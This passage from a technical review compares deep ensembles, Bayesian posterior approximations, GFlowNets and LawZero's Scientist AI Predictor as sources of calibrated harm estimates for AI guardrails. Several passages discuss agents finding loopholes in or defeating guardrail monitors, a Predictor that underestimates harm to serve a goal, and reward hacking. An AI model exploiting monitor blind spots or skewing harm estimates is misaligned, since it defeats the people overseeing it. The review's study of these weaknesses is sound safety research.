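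Theory suggests that this division can differ greatly from the posterior. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) analyses an idealised form of training that always moves downhill on the loss. It proves that a network's probability of ending up in a given local minimum equals the share of random starting points that lead there. Posterior sampling instead picks a minimum in proportion to the evidence for it, which is the total of prior times likelihood over the surrounding region (*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2017).

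Suppose that 95 per cent of starting points lead to the deletion hypothesis and 5 per cent to the access hypothesis, although their posterior weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Five trained networks would all learn the deletion hypothesis 77 per cent of the time, whereas five draws from the posterior would all be that hypothesis only 17 per cent of the time. Adding networks wouldn't correct the mismatch with the posterior, because even an infinitely large ensemble would give the key replacement a harm probability of 0.05 instead of 0.30.

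Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, point to a similar mismatch in infinitely wide networks, where the predictions of trained networks follow a bell-shaped distribution that does not have the form of a Bayesian posterior. They also studied a method that needs less computation, in which one network is trained to imitate a fixed random network and its squared error serves as the measure of uncertainty. At infinite width, the expected squared error matches the variance of an ensemble. By changing the network being imitated, they obtained errors that match the spread of the exact posterior, and from these they built a way to sample it. This removes the mismatch in theory, but only in the idealised limit of infinite width.

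Izmailov and colleagues found that, in networks of ordinary size, their posterior average did much worse than an ensemble on badly corrupted photographs. This would be very surprising if the ensemble's members were draws from the same posterior. The ensemble did better on these photographs because weight decay had moved its members away from the posterior.

### Attempts to make ensembles Bayesian

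Making an ensemble's members repel one another can bring the ensemble closer to the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, worried that independently trained networks can collapse into the same function, so that adding more of them brings no benefit. They added a term to each training step that pushes a network's weights away from those of the other members, in directions set by a measure of how similar the weights are. They showed that, with a suitable form of this term, the ensemble converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity.

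But networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so an ensemble may be less diverse than its weights suggest. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried pushing the networks' outputs apart. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists later versions that apply the repulsion to the networks' internal features or to how their outputs respond to small changes in the input.

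Repelling outputs wouldn't necessarily help with the encryption key, because D'Angelo and Fortuin compare outputs on batches of training examples, where the deletion and access functions always give the same outputs. A developer would have to compare the networks on other inputs, for instance by training them to disagree about unlabelled cases.

Wild and colleagues tested whether such corrections matter in practice by comparing ordinary ensembles with two variants, one with random noise added during training and one with both noise and repulsion. In theory, each variant converges to a well-defined target distribution, which can be the posterior for the noise-only variant. None of the three methods was consistently best across eight standard prediction tasks.

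Their explanation is that a realistic ensemble has far fewer members than the loss has local minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members each ended up alone in a minimum, and neither the noise nor the repulsion moved them far. A better sampling rule is therefore unlikely to improve an ensemble of five by much. The full posterior might still be better, since none of the methods came close to covering it.

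Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues defend the ordinary ensemble in another way, using empirical Bayes, which means choosing the prior based on the data. They look for the prior, of any form, that gives the training data the highest probability. Any such prior puts all its weight on the networks that fit the data best. Since those networks all have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. If training finds five networks with the best possible fit, an equal weight on each is one such prior, and the ensemble's average is then an exact Bayesian average. This doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who hold the prior fixed.

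The result is correct, but it gives little reason to rely on an ensemble in a guardrail. The deletion and access hypotheses fit the log equally well, so the log has the same probability under a prior of 70 to 30, 99 to 1 or 100 to 0. If all five networks learn the deletion function, the ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that rules out the access function. By the same reasoning, so does a single network that learns the deletion function. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can't determine which of these priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that all of them may be too strong.

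Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked how much of the Bayesian uncertainty an ensemble captures. They made a reference estimate by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of the data, and proved that this kind of estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow. Part of the estimate comes from randomness in training, which is all that an ordinary ensemble varies, and the rest comes from which examples happened to be in the data.

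On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the data component was about 11 per cent as large as the training component, so the ensemble captured nearly nine-tenths of the total. On 900 images of skin lesions, the data component was 66 per cent as large, and the ensemble captured only about half. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most of the uncertainty, but the skin-lesion result suggests they capture less when data are scarce. The proof also assumes that one hypothesis is true and that enough data would identify it, which fails for the deletion and access hypotheses.

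### When all the networks make the same mistake

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, explains that an ensemble's loss can't exceed the average loss of its members under measures such as the log score. This holds wherever the networks come from, and for the log score it follows from the concavity of the logarithm. Suppose that two of the company's five networks have learned the access function and the key replacement proves harmful. The ensemble's forecast of 0.40 has a loss of 0.92, while the five separate forecasts have an average loss of 3.60. But if all five networks have learned the deletion function, the ensemble and each of its members have a loss of 5.99.

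The researcher who defended Bengio's programme thought that shared mistakes were common and that combining five networks did little to help with unfamiliar inputs. In one well-known story, a network trained to recognise types of tank learned to tell day from night instead. An agent trained to collect coins learned to run to the right, because that was where the coins had been. When one pattern is much easier to learn than the others, every network in an ensemble may learn it, even though each starts from a different random point. Nothing in ordinary ensemble training prevents this, though experiments are needed to show how often it happens.

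Larger networks may disagree even less. The sceptical commenter suggested that a big network already behaves like an ensemble internally, so draws from the posterior would vary little and a few would be enough. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found some support for this. Wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less with one another, although their accuracy hardly changed. When Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers into ensembles of different sizes, the larger ensembles disagreed less with one another about unfamiliar images.

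When the networks in an ensemble disagree less, the average of a small sample is closer to the average of a large one, but there is also less disagreement to warn of an unfamiliar action. Disagreement may still be higher for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones, since wider networks in the digit experiment were slightly better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, whatever their starting weights. That seems too strong, because the formula that Zanger and colleagues use still gives such networks a spread of predictions away from the training data.

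The sceptic replied to the tank story that using a posterior would lead to the same mistake. If the prior comes from the network's own architecture, most of the posterior weight will go to networks that have learned the easy pattern. In the experiment with added pixels, averaging over the posterior did no better than an ensemble of ten, which is consistent with this. The defender agreed that a Bayesian learner with such a prior should behave much like a very large ensemble. It might still need less computing than the ensemble, be easier to prove things about, or have a prior that people can read and change.

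The sceptic agreed that models people can read would be useful, but thought that an ensemble of them would bring most of the benefit without a posterior. The sceptic had earlier suggested that anyone with a better prior could add it to ordinary training as a penalty on the functions it disfavours. Such a penalty would change which function a network tends to learn, but it wouldn't make the share of networks that learn each function match that function's posterior probability. Suppose that a better prior gives the deletion and access hypotheses weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Training that finds the most probable function will find the deletion function every time. All five networks will then give the key replacement a harm probability of 0.0025, while the posterior gives 0.30.

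## Training one network to output the posterior probability of harm

A developer could also train a network to output the 0.30 directly, which is called amortised inference. The most compute-intensive part of the Bayesian calculation happens once, during training, and answering each later question takes a single pass through the network.

The simplest version uses simulated worlds, in which a computer draws a hypothesis from the prior and uses it to generate a log of 10,000 actions and the outcome of one more action, such as a key replacement. The computer repeats this many times, and the developer trains the network to predict the outcome from the log and the action. Among simulated worlds whose logs look like the company's, the access hypothesis is true in 30 per cent, so replacing the key causes harm in about 30 per cent. In those worlds a forecast of 0.30 has an average log score of 0.61,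 while a forecast of 0.0025 scores 1.80. Training the network to minimise the log score therefore moves its forecast towards the posterior average.

This network is trained on many key replacements, some harmful and some not, whereas the company's classifier was trained on none. Training it also doesn't require listing the hypotheses. If harm could depend on any combination of 50 features, there would be about 10^15 hypotheses, far too many to average over one by one, but a computer can easily draw from them at random.

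The result is still an approximation. Hardly any simulated log will match the company's exactly, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. The developer also has to simulate realistic logs, which is very hard when the hypotheses concern the whole world.

### Building hypotheses piece by piece

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) uses the real data instead of simulated logs. It builds an object one piece at a time and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward. If the objects are hypotheses and the reward is prior times likelihood, the network samples from the posterior. The developer must be able to calculate the reward of any hypothesis, but doesn't have to add up the rewards of all of them.

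Suppose a GFlowNet builds the four hypotheses about the backup update in two steps. It first chooses whether the update clashes with the company's systems, and then fills in the details.

| Hypothesis | Reward | First choice | Second choice | Probability of building it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.035 | No clash, 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Glitch | 0.010 | No clash, 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Compatibility | 0.004 | Clash, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
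| Format | 0.001 | Clash, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The "flow" in the name is like water running through branching pipes. A total of 0.050 enters at the start, 0.045 goes to the "no clash" branch and 0.005 to the other, and the amount that reaches each hypothesis equals its reward. The probability of choosing a branch is the fraction of the incoming water that flows into it.

An untrained network doesn't know these shares, so it learns them along with an estimate Z of the total. For every hypothesis, training tries to make

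Z × P(first choice) × P(second choice | first choice) = reward

If the network starts with Z at 0.050 and a probability of 0.5 for every choice, the left-hand side for the format hypothesis is 0.0125, or 12.5 times its reward. The training loss is the square of the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.4, and reducing it makes the network build the format hypothesis less often. When the loss is zero for all four hypotheses, the network samples exactly from the posterior.

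The equation needs a correction when the same object can be built in several orders. For example, a hypothesis that lists two causes of harm could start with either one. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) gives the general condition, which multiplies the right-hand side by the probabilities of retracing the steps. For text written from left to right, these probabilities are all 1, because each sentence has only one previous state.

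GFlowNets began in 2021 as a kind of reinforcement learning designed to produce varied results, according to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), and researchers soon used them to design molecules, infer causal structures and reconstruct evolutionary trees. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, so here it would learn to build the routine hypothesis every time, and the guardrail would again use a point estimate of 0.001.

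A GFlowNet can also become overconfident. Suppose it stops choosing the "clash" branch early in training and sets Z to 0.045. The equation then holds exactly for the routine and glitch hypotheses, the only ones it still builds. Its training loss is therefore zero, but its estimate of harm is 0.003 instead of 0.0287. One remedy is to also train it on hypotheses from another source, such as a list of possible disasters written by engineers. This doesn't distort the posterior, because the equation has to hold for every hypothesis, whatever its source.

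### Sampling hidden reasoning

The same method works on text. Suppose a report says that an agent replaced an archive's key, and later that nobody could open the archive. Many unstated chains of reasoning Z could connect the beginning X to the ending Y, and their posterior is

P(Z | X, Y) ∝ P(Z | X) × P(Y | X, Z)

A language model can calculate the right-hand side for any given Z. But it writes from left to right, so it can't easily sample reasoning that fits an ending it hasn't yet written. Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues used GFlowNets for this problem in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023). According to *GFlowPO* (2026), a paper on prompt search, they applied the method to filling in missing text and to chain-of-thought reasoning.

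Follow-up papers in 2025 applied GFlowNets to mathematical problems, puzzles and the search for varied attacks on language models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* samples hidden reasoning about images, and argues that aiming for the posterior inherently prevents reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. "Inherently" seems too strong, because a model that overrates a bad explanation will sample it too often. According to *GFlowPO*, GFlowNets are useful for language models mainly because they produce varied samples and can train on samples from any source. Neither benefit requires well-calibrated probabilities of rare harms, so this work is only indirect evidence that GFlowNets would work as a guardrail.

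### The Scientist AI Predictor

LawZero's Scientist AI, in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, would amortise a posterior over statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Each valid statement has its own yes-or-no variable. A valid statement has to be either true or false, so "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Yoshua uttered Hello!" qualify, but "Hello!" does not. A network called the Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true given x. The prior covers causal models of the world, written as programs, and favours short ones.

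Before training, another process sorts the raw text. It records measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else only as something somebody said. If an employee wrote "the backups are fine", the data would show only that the employee wrote it. The Predictor would have to judge whether the backups were fine or the employee hadn't checked.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the data. Whenever the data record a claim, the truth of that claim must be among them. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over the Explainer's proposals:

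Q(harm) ≈ Σ_z Q(z) × Q(harm | z)

In the backup example, the Predictor might directly estimate a harm probability of 0.004. If the Explainer proposes the statement "this update changes the backup format", the Predictor might give that statement a probability of 0.02 and estimate the probability of harm as 0.90 if the statement is true and 0.011 if it is false. The weighted average is about 0.029, and the guardrail refers the update. But if the Explainer proposes only the compatibility problem, and the Predictor does not account for the format when estimating harm under the alternative, the average is 0.011 and the update goes ahead.

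The guardrail uses the same Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of a harmful event H if it releases the answer, and again if it releases nothing. It withholds the answer when

log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designer chooses (and has nothing to do with the α of the shortlist rule). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55 per cent chance of working, but estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it. If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, the difference in log-odds would be about 3.7.

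As in Bengio's earlier proposal, the designers describe H in ordinary language, and every reasonable reading of the description counts towards the estimated risk.

Small risks can still accumulate. With α at 0.5, ten answers that each raised the log-odds by just under 0.5 would all pass. If the increases add up, they could raise the risk from 0.0001 to nearly 0.015. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but they leave open how to divide it among individual answers.

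### Overconfidence in the Predictor itself

The Predictor is a single trained network, so it could be as overconfident about the encryption key as the company's classifier was. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this mainly through the training objective. An ordinary classifier learns only from labelled examples, and none of them show the result of discarding a key. The Predictor's objective also penalises probabilities that contradict one another, so the Predictor can train on questions that nobody has answered. They require a minimum share of the training questions to concern harm.

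Consistency alone isn't enough, because a Predictor can be consistent while putting all its probability on the deletion hypothesis and giving the key a harm probability of 0.0025. The objective must also penalise the Predictor for giving the access hypothesis less weight than the prior and the data justify, and training must find and correct that error. The paper describes the properties the objective needs, including having the exact posterior as its only minimum, but it doesn't supply a finished training algorithm.

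The paper's formal result about overconfidence concerns what it calls epistemic caution. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that extreme. For example, the posterior probability of harm from the backup update is 0.0287, so with ρ at 0.02 the Predictor would fail if it answered below 0.01. The paper proves that the share of deployment questions on which the Predictor fails in this way falls to zero as training continues.

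The proof is short because it follows almost directly from an earlier assumption. Any failure requires an error larger than ρ/2, and the paper assumes that the share of deployment questions with errors that large goes to zero. That assumption is in doubt, because a trained network may not come close to the posterior on unfamiliar questions. The result shows that a sufficiently accurate Predictor would be cautious, but it gives no reason to expect a real one to be that accurate after a realistic amount of training.

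Even if the assumption is true, some overconfident answers will remain after any finite amount of training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare such answers to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach new conditions. Even if these errors are rare among ordinary questions, they may be common among the questions that matter, because an agent looking for the action with the lowest estimated harm will tend to find them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that an agent trained separately from a guardrail might find loopholes in it, and called the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes training the two together as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to favour actions about which the guardrail is unsure. This wouldn't help with LawZero's first planned product, which would check other companies' agents.

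Averaging over explanations is another defence, and *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested how closely current language models' direct answers match such averages. It asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probability of each possible explanation and of the event under each one. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the mean difference between the direct answer and the average calculated from the other answers was less than 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with a mean difference of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points near a probability of one half.

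Averaging didn't reliably improve the answers. In the cases where its two answers differed most, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64 per cent of the time. But for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had a smaller mean error. DeepSeek's mistakes were mainly in the probabilities it gave to the explanations, which an explicit average depends on most.

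The gap between the two answers was more useful as a warning. When it was large, the direct answers had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as big as when it was small, and calculating the gap doesn't require knowing the true probability. A guardrail could refer cases with a large gap to a person, as it might when the members of an ensemble disagree. But if a network leaves the access hypothesis out of both answers, there may be no gap. None of these models was trained on the Scientist AI objective, and Potash kept the true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the test doesn't cover probabilities of harm near the company's threshold of 0.02.

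Bengio and colleagues also suggest safety margins. If the Predictor's error is almost always below 0.005, a guardrail that should refer actions above 0.02 can refer them above 0.015. This margin handles small errors well, but if the Predictor gives the key replacement 0.0025, the margin would have to be at least 0.0175 to catch it, and the guardrail would then refer every action rated at 0.0025 or more. Choosing a suitable margin requires knowing how large the errors are, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring them to later work. In the interview, Bengio said he had a recipe for training the system to estimate its own error. That estimate would also come from a trained network, so it might be just as wrong about unfamiliar questions.

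The remaining defence is to abstain when uncertainty is large. This works when the Predictor outputs 0.30, but when it outputs 0.0025 with high confidence, the system has no reason to abstain.

A better reason to expect the Predictor to get the key right is that it would learn from far more than the company's log. Many texts explain that encrypted files are unreadable without the key, which would favour the access hypothesis. Bengio also argues that a model that learns causes predicts better in new situations, because the mechanisms stay the same when circumstances change. These are advantages over a classifier trained on 10,000 log entries. But an ensemble of language models could learn from the same texts, so the wider data alone would not make the Predictor better than an ensemble.

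### What the safety theorem leaves out

The paper's main safety theorem concerns a different danger, a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm in a way that serves some goal. It bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar values of the training objective. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first should be small because a dangerous Predictor needs a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, and the second because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Nobody has calculated either quantity for a real system.

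They illustrate the first quantity with a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 errors about each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters because a single misunderstanding can produce thousands of errors in the same direction. A Predictor that had learned the deletion rule but not the access rule would underestimate the risk of every key replacement, even if it had no goal.

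The paper excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its accuracy results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. It specifies what the process that prepares the training data must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. It also only partly solves the problem of extracting information that a network has learned but doesn't output.

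### Missing comparisons and doubts about feasibility

Neither LawZero's research page nor the 2026 paper reports a test of the Predictor against an ensemble or an ordinary classifier. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two planned experiments. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune an existing large model with the new objective, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. LawZero would mainly measure the models' honesty and whether they lose capability. These comparisons could show that the new training makes a model more honest, but not whether it estimates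 unfamiliar harms better than an ensemble does.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing needed. Bengio broadly agreed, but thought a guardrail could use less than the agent because it only has to predict harm. This is hard to reconcile with his criticism of the small monitors in use today, which he said a smarter agent could defeat. If the guardrail does need as much computing as the agent, the fair comparison would be with an ensemble of smaller models that together use the same amount as the guardrail.

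Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that the Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because if it were, AI companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't understand the method because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition left them little attention for anything except small improvements to their current approach. This plausibly explains their lack of interest, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

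For unfamiliar actions, the most important doubt is about the source of the verified facts. Most would come from mathematics, programs and science, while the questions people care about are often about psychology or politics. Wiblin could imagine the Predictor's training carrying over well to those subjects, or failing completely. Bengio replied that if it failed, the Predictor would have low confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what a cautious guardrail needs.

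But neural networks often stay confident when they fail, as the small experiments with synthetic data showed, and Bengio offered no experiment showing that the new objective changes this. LawZero could test it on a small Predictor by leaving psychological findings with known answers out of the training data, then checking whether the Predictor is less confident on the ones it gets wrong.

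## Posterior approximations and ensembles compared on shifted data

Researchers have run many tests comparing ensembles with posterior methods simpler than LawZero's Predictor. These methods approximate the posterior over the weights of an ordinary neural network. Most of the tests use small photographs. The researchers train models on clean images, then test them on images damaged with noise or blur, or on pictures of something else.

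### Five approximations and their costs

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact posterior. It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape, where lower ground means more probable weights. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it for many tiny steps and records where it stops. With enough repetitions, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. But every step requires a full pass through the training data, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of steps.

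The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a trained network. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the fit to the data, and narrow where it affects the fit a lot. For a network with a million weights, the full table of these sensitivities has a trillion entries, so engineers simplify the table or apply the method only to the last layer, as Kristiadi and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

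SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) also builds a bell-shaped distribution near a trained network. It continues training with a constant step size, saves the weights after each epoch, and calculates the distribution's centre and width from the saved weights.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family chosen in advance, usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centres and widths of the curves to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Because the curves are independent, the approximation ignores any correlation between weights.

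Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units at each step. Dropout sampling also does this at prediction time, so the network gives a slightly different answer on every pass. The average of these answers approximates the posterior average.

Apart from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, these methods usually describe the neighbourhood of one trained solution, whereas an ensemble contains several solutions but doesn't describe their neighbourhoods. If the company's network has learned the deletion function, the other four methods will probably produce small variations of that function, while each new ensemble member is another chance to find the access function.

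Three studies indicate how much computation the methods need. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer image network. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) timed variational inference. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation needed for the other methods.

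| Method | Training, in ordinary networks | Storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 sets of weights | 5 passes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | About 300,000 | 720 sets | 720 passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | Slightly more than 1 | 1 set and a table for the last layer | 1 pass, plus sampling in the last layer |
| SWAG | About 2, before tuning | About 100 sets | 200 passes |
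| Variational inference | 3 to 11 | 2 numbers for each weight | 20 passes |
| Dropout sampling | 1 | 1 set | 1 pass for each sample |

The figure for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo compares over 60 million epochs of sampling with an assumed 200 epochs of training for an ordinary network. The other figures also depend on the settings used in each study. Most of the approximations take less compute to train than five networks but need more passes for each prediction, which matters for a guardrail that has to check every action.

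### Tests from 2019 to 2023

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of how the accuracy and calibration of popular methods change as inputs move away from the training data. Ensembles did best and variational inference did worst, according to the summary in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023). Later studies copied the design, training a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, testing it on copies damaged in 16 ways at five strengths, and checking whether it is less certain about pictures of house numbers.

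Variational inference is a crude approximation, so its poor result might have come from the approximation rather than the posterior. To study the posterior itself, Izmailov and colleagues used 512 of Google's specialised chips to collect 720 samples for CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, the posterior average beat an ensemble of 50 networks in both accuracy and log score.

The posterior average was also slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.881 against the ensemble's 0.853 for house numbers, and 0.857 against 0.853 for photographs of other kinds of object. A purpose-built detector reached 0.991 and 0.882, respectively. On damaged photographs, however, the posterior average did worst of all the methods. Some of the same researchers later traced this to the weights on constant inputs described earlier.

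The sampling run also illustrates why averaging can work. For some photographs, the probability assigned to the correct class swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that nearly all the sampled networks may be highly overconfident while their average remains well calibrated.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers trained without flipped and shifted copies of the photographs, because such copies complicate the likelihood. Training normally uses them, so their ensemble may have been weaker than a practical one. Jordahn and colleagues also point out that other researchers have since questioned whether the samples covered the whole posterior.

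Seligmann and colleagues used six datasets from WILDS, a collection built around changes that occur in real applications, rather than artificially damaged photographs. One task uses images to help target humanitarian aid, three are image classification tasks, and two are text classification tasks. For all but the aid task, they fine-tuned a network already trained on a similar task.

They also used a signed version of the calibration error, which is negative when a classifier is overconfident. If a classifier is 90 per cent confident on average and right 80 per cent of the time, the ordinary error is 0.10 and the signed error is −0.10. For a guardrail, overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence.

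Combining several posterior approximations into an ensemble generally improved both accuracy and calibration substantially. The exception was fine-tuning large language models to classify text, where variational inference on the last layer was far more accurate than the other methods and SWAG had the best calibration. This may be because every member of a fine-tuned ensemble starts from the same pretrained weights, which limits how much the members can differ.

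The two studies disagree about which low-compute method best matches the near-exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that an ensemble's predictions were closer to it than those of standard variational inference. Seligmann and colleagues found that newer approximations built around one solution were closer than an ensemble. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the near-exact posterior did worst on damaged photographs, and a method that copied it perfectly would do equally badly there.

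### Giving each member of an ensemble a posterior

A developer can combine the two approaches by training several networks and then building an approximate posterior around each one. The combination should cover more of the posterior than either method alone, and Jordahn and colleagues tested whether it gives better predictions.

They trained two sizes of image network on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), a small language model to judge whether sentences are positive or negative, and a network to predict the energies of molecules. They trained each of these 30 times from different random starts, then drew 30 random groups of each size (2, 5, 10 and 20) from the 30 copies. They scored each group as a plain ensemble and again after building posteriors around its members with SWAG or last-layer Laplace. They also tried a refined Laplace method that can learn posteriors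 that aren't bell-shaped. Because the plain and Bayesian versions began with the same trained networks, luck in training can't explain much of the difference between them.

The table gives log scores for SWAG, which was usually the best of the three on small groups. Lower is better.

| Task | 1 plain | 1 with SWAG | 5 plain | 5 with SWAG | 20 plain | 20 with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.222 | 0.180 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.143 |
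| CIFAR-10, large network | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.755 | 0.772 |
| Sentiment | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.388 | 0.397 |

Adding a posterior approximation improved a single network on every task. Adding one to an ensemble of five networks gave mixed results. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble was ahead on every task except molecules, where SWAG kept a small lead. But an ensemble that used only the centre of each SWAG distribution did even better on molecules, so the gain came from better weights and not from uncertainty about them.

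The CIFAR-100 results suggest why the advantage disappears. A single network with SWAG was right 74.4 per cent of the time, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, with a calibration error of only 0.020. Twenty of them together were right 79.4 per cent of the time. But averaging forecasts can't raise confidence above the members' average, so the group's confidence stayed near 74 per cent or fell below it. This made the group underconfident and raised its calibration error to 0.079. The plain ensemble of 20 had a lower calibration error, 0.049, because its members started out overconfident and averaging corrected some of that.

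Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Taking more than 200 samples from the posteriors made no difference. Allowing the members unequal weights didn't help either, because the best weights were almost exactly equal. On the two image tasks where they tried it, shrinking the distributions around the members nearly always improved the log score. Shrinking them all the way would turn the combination back into an ensemble of single networks.

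The researchers tested unfamiliar inputs by mixing the test data with house numbers or other photographs, financial news in place of the original sentences, and molecules from another collection. The posterior methods had higher AUROCs than plain ensembles at every ensemble size, but the researchers called the lead "very small" with 10 or 20 members. They show these results only as plots. The best posterior method varied from task to task, so a developer couldn't know in advance which one to choose.

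Even if one method were clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, that would be weak evidence that it gives a guardrail better harm probabilities. Underconfidence could raise its AUROC without improving those probabilities.

The comparison gave each method the same number of members, which favours the posterior methods. SWAG doubled the training for the small image network from roughly 100 epochs to 200, so a fair comparison is between one network with SWAG and an ensemble of two networks without it. The two-network ensemble had better log scores (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 (0.175 against 0.180), CIFAR-100 (0.885 against 0.960) and sentiment (0.397 against 0.401). For the large image network, SWAG added only 25 epochs to 200, and one network with SWAG scored better than the two-network ensemble (0.146 against 0.161).

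Tuning makes the comparison even less favorable to SWAG. The researchers tried 21 step sizes for every SWAG posterior, which for the small image network takes up to 2,100 extra epochs, enough to train 21 more networks. A plain ensemble of 20 has a log score of 0.139 on CIFAR-10, much better than the single tuned posterior's 0.180. A developer could avoid most of this extra compute by reusing one step size, perhaps with slightly worse results. Last-layer Laplace needs much less compute, and it improved the small network's score from 0.222 to 0.208. Jordahn and colleagues recommend it where memory allows only a few networks, and plain ensembles otherwise.

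### Variational inference on a similar budget

Farris and colleagues compared methods that used more nearly equal amounts of computing. They predicted the energies of arrangements of atoms, which chemists otherwise calculate with slow quantum simulations. An ensemble of five small networks took 1.3 hours to train on the full data, and two versions of variational inference took 1.2 and 0.9 hours. One version gives every weight an independent normal distribution, and the other, called radial, links the weights through a shared random length. The main experiment used 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, with models trained on either the full training set or a fifth of the data.

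| Training data | Method | Average error (meV per atom) | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Ensemble | 6 | −4.2 | 0.10 |
| Full | Independent | 21 | −2.9 | 0.13 |
| Full | Radial | 21 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
| One fifth | Ensemble | 35 | −3.3 | 0.20 |
| One fifth | Independent | 54 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| One fifth | Radial | 77 | 58 | 0.05 |

(Log scores can be negative here because the forecasts are densities over a continuous quantity.)

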